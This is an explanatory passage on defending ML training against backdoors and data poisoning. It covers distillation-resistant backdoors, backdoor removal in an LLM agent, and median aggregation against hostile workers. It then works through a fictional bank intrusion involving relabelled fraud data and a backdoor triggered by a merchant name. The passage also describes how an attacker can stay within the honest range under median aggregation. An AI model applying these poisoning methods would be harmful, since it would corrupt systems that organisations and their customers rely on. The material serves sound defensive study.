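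Distillation, which trains a new model to copy the old one's answers on clean data, usually removes a backdoor with an artificial trigger. The trigger never appears in the clean data, so the new model never learns the old one's response to it. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survives distillation. It changes only the labels of training images that contain naturally occurring patterns. Clean data contain the same patterns, so the old model passed on its false answers, and the attack still succeeded more than 96% of the time. These were image models, but the result is a good reason for the bank not to use a suspect model's scores as training labels for its replacement.

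A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor from a model without knowing its trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which the defender trains a second backdoor into the model, with a known trigger, and then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor will disappear too. In 115 experiments on the language model Qwen3-8B, adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. About 15% survived intact and 10% survived in a weaker form. In the other 19%, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action.

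Removing the second backdoor then removed most of what was left of the original one. When Huang and colleagues trained the model to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to recognise the known trigger and refuse, the same was true in 14 of 18 runs. In one repaired model they examined more closely, traces of the original trigger remained in the middle layers even though the model behaved normally. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single model, and a defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't confirm that the repair worked.

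Whether to retrain from scratch then depends on cost. If $q$ is the chance that a backdoor remains, $L$ the loss it would cause and $C$ the cost of retraining, retraining is worthwhile when

$$qL>C.$$

In the earlier examples, there was still a 10% chance of a backdoor after a break-in even if an honest scanner found nothing, and a fraudster could steal $200,000 before the bank reacted. The expected loss from keeping the model is $20,000, which should be far more than the cost of retraining a small classifier. The bank should therefore retrain even if the scan finds nothing. For a large language model, the retraining cost $C$ can be high enough to make repair the better choice.

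### When only some machines are hostile

Developers of large models divide each batch of data among many machines, called workers. Each worker computes a gradient on its share, and a machine called the aggregator combines the results and updates the weights. An intruder may control only a few workers.

Most training programs take the mean of the gradients, which gives a single worker unlimited influence. Suppose ten workers report a value for one weight. Nine report 1 and a hostile one reports 1,000. The mean is

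$$\frac{9\times 1+1{,}000}{10}=100.9,$$

but the median, the middle of the sorted list, is 1. Using the median for each weight is a simple form of robust aggregation, which limits how far a minority of workers can move the result.

The median works only if honest workers are in the majority. With $n$ workers, of which $f$ are hostile, the condition is

$$f<\frac{n}{2}.$$

When more than half the values come from honest workers, the median must fall within the range of the honest values. With five hostile workers out of ten, the median in the example would be 500.5, and with six it would be 1,000.

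A minority of hostile workers can still move the result within the range of honest values. Suppose seven honest workers report 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which have a median of 1.0. If three hostile workers each report 1,000, the median rises to 1.15. It rises by the same amount if they each report 1.2, which nobody would find suspicious. A small push in the same direction at every step could be enough for a backdoor, so robust aggregation limits the damage but doesn't rule it out.

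The median can also discard useful information. If only one worker's data include gift card fraud, that worker's gradient will look unusual and have little effect on the median. Developers can reduce this problem by giving each worker a random sample of the data.

The number of compromised workers is easy to underestimate. A server with eight graphics cards may run eight workers, and anyone with administrator access to that server controls all of them. In a cluster of four such servers, an intruder with that access to two controls half the workers. The workers also need correct data, because even uncompromised workers that train on false labels will report gradients that train the model incorrectly.

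None of this protects against a compromised aggregator, which can ignore the workers' gradients and write arbitrary weights. To remove this single point of failure, each worker could sign its gradient and send it to several machines, which would compute the median separately and compare results. Unlike a long sum, the median doesn't depend on the order in which a machine processes the numbers, so uncompromised machines should get identical results from the same gradients.

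Robust aggregation also affects the response to a breach. If the developer used the mean to combine the workers' updates, the whole model is suspect from the moment the intruder gained control of a single worker. If the developer used the median and can show that the intruder never controlled half the workers, the developer has much less reason to expect large changes to the model, though a backdoor remains possible.

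Later honest training might also remove the backdoor. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) analyses training shared among many parties. In that analysis, an attacker needs a minimum number of consecutive malicious steps to plant a backdoor fully, and enough consecutive honest steps then remove it. But the robot-control backdoor mostly survived 5,000 clean steps, which suggests that a developer can't assume in advance how many steps are enough.

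### Twenty days on the training server

The fictional bank trains its fraud classifier on a single server every Monday evening. An intruder gains administrator access to the server on a Tuesday morning and keeps that access for 20 days, until the bank cuts it off on a Monday morning. Two training runs fall in that period, six and 13 days after the break-in. The true labels are in an archive on a separate machine, which the intruder never reaches.

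The intruder copies the current model on the first day. Before the first run, the intruder relabels 30 of the 120 fraudulent gift card purchases as honest in the server's working copy, so the new model approves all such purchases. For the second run, the intruder leaves the labels alone and alters the loss calculation to plant a backdoor triggered by a merchant's name, then restores the original code. The table shows how well each of five defences would work on its own.

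| Defence | Would prevent | Would reveal | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model | Some adversarial examples developed on the stolen copy | Nothing | The false labels and the backdoor |
| Backdoor scan on a clean machine | Use of the second model, if the scan flags it | Possibly the backdoor | The theft and the false labels |
| Signed data | Training on labels changed before the signature check | False labels in a saved working copy | The theft, labels changed after the check, and the altered loss calculation |
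| Attestation | Release of the data to a server that started with altered software | Changes to the software measured at start-up | The theft, and changes made after an approved start |
| Intrusion detection | Both changes if the bank responds within six days, or the second within 13 | The break-in, the copying of the model, or a changed program file | Changes made only in memory |

The robust model's entry assumes that the intruder did not tamper with its training. Anyone with administrator access to the training server could switch off adversarial training, and the resulting model would probably score better on ordinary payments than the robust one.

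Intrusion detection is the only one of the five that could stop everything after the theft, but at Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days, the bank would discover the intruder one day after the second training run.

Attestation would be much more effective as part of confidential computing. If the signature check and the training both ran inside an isolated virtual machine, an intruder with an administrator's password would still have to defeat the isolation to tamper with either.

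The separate archive makes a full recovery possible. On the Monday it discovers the breach, the bank cancels that evening's training. It checks the three-week-old model from the day before the break-in against a fingerprint stored elsewhere, then restores it. Next, the bank compares the saved working copies with the archive and finds the 30 false labels from the first run. The labels from the second run match the archive. To find out whether the model from that run is sound, the bank can repeat the run on a new server and compare the results.

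The bank still can't simply retrain on everything in the archive. For two weeks, altered models decided which payments to approve, and the bank counts an approved payment as honest unless a customer disputes it. The archive correctly records every dispute so far, but many customers haven't complained yet. In the true labels, 120 of the 200 gift card purchases are fraudulent, or 60%. If fraudsters made another 40 such purchases in those two weeks and nobody has disputed them, the figure falls to

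$$\frac{120}{240}=50\%.$$

The new model's score for these purchases is no longer above the bank's blocking threshold, so it would approve them again. The bank would have reproduced the intruder's result even though it retrained on a clean server with unmodified code and an unaltered archive. It needs to leave the payments from those two weeks out of the training data until customers have had time to dispute them. It can also rescore those payments with the model from before the break-in and investigate the ones that model would have blocked.

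Before the new model goes into service, the bank should run it and the old one on the same payments and list those on which they disagree. A change to 200 purchases among ten million could go unnoticed in overall accuracy, but a cluster of gift card purchases would be much easier to see in the list. Some disagreements will reflect real changes in fraud, so an investigator still has to look at them.

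### If the intruder could only read

Suppose instead that the intruder had a password that allowed reading but not writing. Both new models would then be sound, and a backdoor scan, a signature check and an attestation report would correctly show no problems. None of these checks would reveal that the intruder had stolen the model. Intrusion detection might, if it flagged the transfer out of the network.

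Rebuilding the server would end the intruder's access but wouldn't recover the stolen copy of the model. A robust model is the only one of the five defences that would still help against a fraudster who tests payments on that copy. The bank should also watch for small groups of approved payments that resemble one another and later turn out to be fraudulent. It would also have to treat its customers' data as exposed and may have to notify them.

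It is difficult to show that the intruder had no write access, because finding no changes doesn't prove it. Repeating both training runs from the archived labels would provide better evidence. If the resulting models match those in the registry, apart from rounding, the intruder probably didn't alter the training.

### If the intruder also controlled the archive

Now suppose the intruder changes the same 30 labels in the archive. Retraining on a new server or repeating the original run would reproduce the altered model. Attestation would correctly show that approved software ran, but not that the data was false. A backdoor scan would probably find nothing, since the false labels create no trigger.

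Checking signatures on the data would reveal labels that an intruder rewrote only if the signing key is on another machine. Even then, the intruder might be able to replace the data with an older signed version.

Intrusion detection has a second machine to watch, but changing the archive takes only one short visit.

If the bank has no backup of the archive from before the break-in, it has to check labels against something the intruder didn't control, such as customers' original complaints. A random sample of 10,000 of the ten million payments would have only about a 3% chance of including any of the 30 false labels. The model from before the break-in can narrow the search, because it disagrees with the retrained model about gift card purchases. The altered archive lists 110 of those purchases as honest, 30 of them falsely. Checking ten of the 110 at random would find at least one false label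 about 96% of the time, and the bank could then check the rest.

This comparison works only while the old model and the complaints still exist. An intruder who controlled the archive for more than a year could have influenced every label in the training data, and the bank might then have no model from before the break-in to compare with the new one.
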